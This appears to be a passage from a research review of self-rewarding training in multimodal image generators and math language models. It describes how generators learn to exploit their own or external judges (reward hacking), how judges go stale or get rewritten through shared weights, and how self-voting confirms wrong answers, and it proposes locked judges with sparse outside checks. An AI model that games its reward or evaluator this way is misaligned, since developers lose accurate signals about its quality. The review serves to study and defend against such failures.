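Three people who knew nothing about the systems compared images for 100 prompts. Leaving out ties, they judged the original model's image more faithful to the prompt 68% of the time against the frozen-judge version and 74% against the shared-judge version. They had no clear preference in rendering quality. When they found a trained model's image less faithful, they most often blamed the action or pose (41% of cases with the frozen judge and 44% with the shared one), followed by spatial relations and the scene. They rarely cited the wrong kind of object. GenEval doesn't test actions, so its scores may understate the damage.

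### A frozen judge goes out of date

A frozen judge can pass the same test throughout training and still become worse at judging the generator's current images. Chen and Pan measured how closely the judge's ranking of those images matched an external panel's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over 2,000 steps, a decline they call staleness. Part of the decline could have occurred because training removed the images the judge dislikes, leaving images that may differ less in quality and be harder to rank. Either way, a developer can no longer reliably use the judge's scores to identify the better images.

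Updating the judge on its own labels helped only temporarily. Chen and Pan ran five rounds of 2,000 steps and, between rounds, retrained the judge on the generator's current images, which the judge itself had labelled. Agreement recovered after each update but declined again within every round, and its peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth. Because the labels came from the judge, they contained no information about which of its verdicts were wrong.

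The overall failure also appeared in Show-o2, a newer relative of Show-o with about 1.5 billion parameters and a different kind of latent. Its GenEval score fell from 0.730 to 0.694 and its DPG-Bench score from 85.0 to 82.1. Chen and Pan didn't repeat the four-way comparison on Show-o2, so the results don't show whether exploitation or rewriting caused the drop. But they locked the judge after the first 250 steps, so exploitation is the more likely cause of most of the loss.

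### Locking the judge and checking a few images

Locking the judge stops the rewriting but not the exploitation, so the repair that Chen and Pan propose also brings in outside evidence:

1. For the first 250 steps, the judge reads the changing shared weights, so that it can follow the generator's early changes. Training then saves a copy of those weights and uses only the copy for scoring.
2. The locked judge scores each latent four times, once as it is and three times with increasing amounts of noise mixed in. The reward is the sum, so an image has to match the prompt in all four versions.
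3. The current shared weights also score each image. If they rate it much higher than the locked judge does, the weights have drifted towards overrating that kind of image. The method averages the squared differences across the 12 images, smooths them over time and triggers an external check when the result is high compared with recent steps. This happens on about a quarter of steps.
4. On those steps, the method decodes the three images with the largest positive differences and sends them to the external panel. The panel's scores replace the self-reward for those three. Three images in 12, on a quarter of steps, comes to about one output in 16.
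5. The other nine images in the group get a correction based on what the checks have found so far:

corrected reward = self-reward + b₀ + b₁ × (current score − locked score)

The method fits b₀ and b₁ to the images the panel has checked, and b₁ stayed negative after the lock. For example, if b₀ is 0 and b₁ is −0.5, the method lowers the reward by 0.4 for an image that the current weights overrate by 0.8.

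| Source of reward | Outputs checked externally | Scale-RAE: GenEval | Scale-RAE: DPG-Bench | Show-o2: GenEval | Seconds per step (Scale-RAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 0.495 | 76.9 | 0.730 | n/a |
| Locked self-judge alone | none | 0.449 | 74.5 | 0.694 | 2.5 |
| External panel alone | all | 0.515 | 77.8 | 0.743 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | all | 0.560 | 79.0 | 0.768 | 10.4 |
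| Locked self-judge and panel, fixed schedule | 1 in 16 | 0.544 | 78.3 | 0.755 | 2.6 |
| The same, scoring at four noise levels | 1 in 16 | 0.585 | 80.5 | 0.780 | 2.9 |
| Full repair | 1 in 16 | 0.602 | 81.3 | 0.792 | 2.9 |

On Scale-RAE, the full repair scored 15 points higher on GenEval than the locked self-judge alone. The external checks added more than 9 of those points, scoring at several noise levels added 4, and choosing which images to check added about 2. Choosing carefully mattered more when checks were scarce. With one output in 64 checked, the full repair scored 0.535, while choosing images on a fixed schedule scored 0.501, barely above the untrained model. The 0.501 score suggests that scoring at several noise levels wouldn't be enough without the checks, but Chen and Pan don't report a run that would settle it.

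The self-judge was still useful. Combining it with the panel, which scored only one output in 16, gave better images than having the panel score every output. This is good evidence for a limited version of the first position, in which the understanding branch supplies most of the reward and an independent judge corrects it.

This comparison does not show that the self-judge is better than a strong external judge, because the Qwen model scored only finished pictures, while the full repair also scored noisy latents. Without that extra scoring, training with the self-judge and panel together gave lower results than training with Qwen on both benchmarks. However, a majority of human raters preferred the repaired model's image on 58 prompts and the Qwen-trained model's on 34.

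Chen and Pan also tried penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point, a common defence against reward hacking. They tested seven penalty strengths, including zero, with the shared judge and five seeds each. No run raised the self-reward by at least 1.9 without a noticeable fall in the panel's score. Requiring the self-reward to rise is odd, because it counts a rise in the suspect reward as learning. The penalty did limit the damage, but the panel's median score was below its starting value at every strength, from −1.19 with no penalty to −0.07 with the strongest.

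### External judges have blind spots too

Replacing the self-judge with a panel doesn't end reward hacking. In Chen and Pan's runs without the extra noise levels, Scale-RAE's GenEval score peaked when the panel scored one output in 16 and fell as it scored more. When the panel scored every output, the generator learned to raise the panel's score, which rose four times as much as under the full repair, but the images did worse on both benchmarks.

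In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on rewards from HPS (the preference model in Chen and Pan's panel), an object detector, a multimodal model fine-tuned to check prompts, or HPS and the detector together. Each reward mainly improved the measures most like itself. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. Training on the detector or the prompt checker produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, and scores for visual appeal fell.

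All four versions produced distorted images, with duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To see why training hadn't discouraged these faults, Hong, Kao and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images in which only one had a visible fault. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half, and HPS did so in 53%, which is close to guessing. Two general measures of image quality gave the faulty image the higher score more often than not.

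The panel in Chen and Pan's experiment includes both HPS and ImageReward, so it may be poor at detecting such faults. The human comparison is therefore more valuable, because people could have seen distortions that the panel missed. The raters found no clear difference in rendering.

The effect on overall quality was mixed. On WISE, the test of world knowledge, training on HPS raised the score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.28 to 0.36. The 7-billion version fell from 0.47 to 0.45, as its aesthetic score rose and its realism score dropped. Adding a judge aimed at visible faults raised the larger model's score to 0.49. That judge was Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an instruction refined automatically on about 200 example images, and it preferred the clean image in 80% of the test pairs. Training on HPS and the detector without the fault judge gave a higher score, 0.52, although the distortions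 remained. Several judges that miss different faults are harder to exploit than one, but a generator can still exploit a fault that they all miss.

*Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) keeps the judge out of the training loop in another way. Each branch of the model learns from inputs that the other produces to challenge it. Two scoring functions, which stay fixed during training, grade the results, but the model could still exploit their errors.

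### When a text model confirms its own mistakes

Some of these effects are easier to measure in text, because a program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, studied language models that reward their own answers. One common method has the model answer a question many times and rewards every answer that agrees with the majority.

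Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, and 12 answers give the same wrong number, three are right and one is a different wrong number. Majority voting gives full reward to the 12 wrong answers and nothing to the three right ones, so 15 of the 16 rewards are backwards. A softer method rewards each answer by how common it is. The most common wrong answer gets a reward of 0.75 and the right one 0.19, which reduces the error but still favours the wrong answer by four to one. Training with either method makes the model more likely to repeat that wrong answer, so the next round of voting is more lopsided. The same process helps when the majority is right.

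Tan and colleagues corrupted correct rewards for arithmetic problems in controlled ways to find out which reward errors do the most harm. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding reward from right ones. False acceptance is therefore the more dangerous fault in a training judge, and it is also the more common one in Show-o and in the medical models in *Verification Mirage*.

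They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems and tested it on six sets of competition-style questions:

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own verdict on its answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| How common each answer was | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Two copies of the model, pooled | 37.5% | 52.8% |
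| Known solutions | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Asking the model to judge its own work halved its accuracy, while majority voting with the same model raised it by 7 points. Pooling answers from two copies of the model raised accuracy further. The copies trained on different problems, and each learned from both copies' answers, with more weight on answers that both found likely. The researchers then merged the copies into one model, which nearly matched the accuracy of training on known solutions without using an outside judge.

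The copies share a starting point, so they also share some errors. When their joint majority was wrong, the rewards were still off by about half on average. The last column shows that every kind of self-reward also lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed, so the models became more consistent partly by losing the ability to find some solutions.

### Why other self-reward methods reported gains

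Self-reward lowered GenEval scores in Chen and Pan's experiments but raised them in GvU, SUDER and UniCorn. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, but no study has varied them one at a time.

Offline scoring probably helps explain the gains from SRUM and UniCorn, because the generator can't keep searching for pictures that the judge overrates. SRUM also anchors the generator to its original pictures, and Jin and colleagues found that removing this anchor noticeably reduced the gain. But GvU and SUDER scored new pictures throughout training.

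Training length doesn't explain GvU's success either. Chen and Pan saw clear damage within 2,000 steps, while GvU improved for 12,000. Steps aren't equivalent across set-ups, because smaller updates change the generator less per step. But X-Omni's GenEval score rose by 13 points, so the model had clearly changed.

GvU does limit that change. Pan and colleagues' training objective penalises moving away from a reference model, whereas Chen and Pan's main runs had no such penalty. The penalty may help keep GvU stable, but it is unlikely to account for a large improvement, judging by the runs in which Chen and Pan added one.

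The form of the reward is a more promising explanation. Scale-RAE's reward comes from a single word, "Yes", so one general impression of the picture can decide it. GvU and SUDER use the probability of every word of the prompt, given the picture. A picture of a van would make the word "truck" less likely even if the judge would have answered "Yes" to the whole prompt. Tan and colleagues also found that the form can matter, since verdicts and votes from one model pushed its accuracy in opposite directions. A generator might still raise a reward based on the prompt's words by writing the prompt into the picture, though Pan and colleagues don't report this.

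*Read It Back* (2026), which uses the same type of reward, argues that a model's understanding branch needn't be stronger than an external judge to do well, because it is better calibrated to the images the model produces. Chen and Pan's frozen judge agreed well with the external panel at first, but it lost most of that agreement as the images changed. It is unknown whether a word-by-word reward would hold up better, because neither GvU nor SUDER tracked its judge's accuracy during training.

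The training prompts also differed. GvU's prompts describe objects with positions, numbers and fine details, much like GenEval's. Chen and Pan used ordinary photo captions and removed any that closely resembled the benchmarks. This difference could have made GvU's gain on GenEval larger, but it doesn't explain why Scale-RAE got worse, because the same model improved when trained on the same captions with Qwen as the judge.

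Model size may also matter. Scale-RAE and Show-o2 are small, and Scale-RAE's judge ranked nearly one pair in five wrongly before training began. A larger model's judge might have fewer flaws to exploit, although a stronger generator might also be better at finding them. Judging from latents may be another weakness, because the judge does not receive the finished picture. Models that re-encode the decoded image before judging it, as Janus-Pro can, might catch some of the errors that Scale-RAE missed.

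Chen and Pan expect capture in autoregressive models whose generator and judge share weights, but they tested only models that produce continuous latents. Training only BAGEL's drawing weights would prevent the judge from being rewritten, but Scale-RAE's judge was also frozen, and training against it still lowered the GenEval score by 7.6 points.
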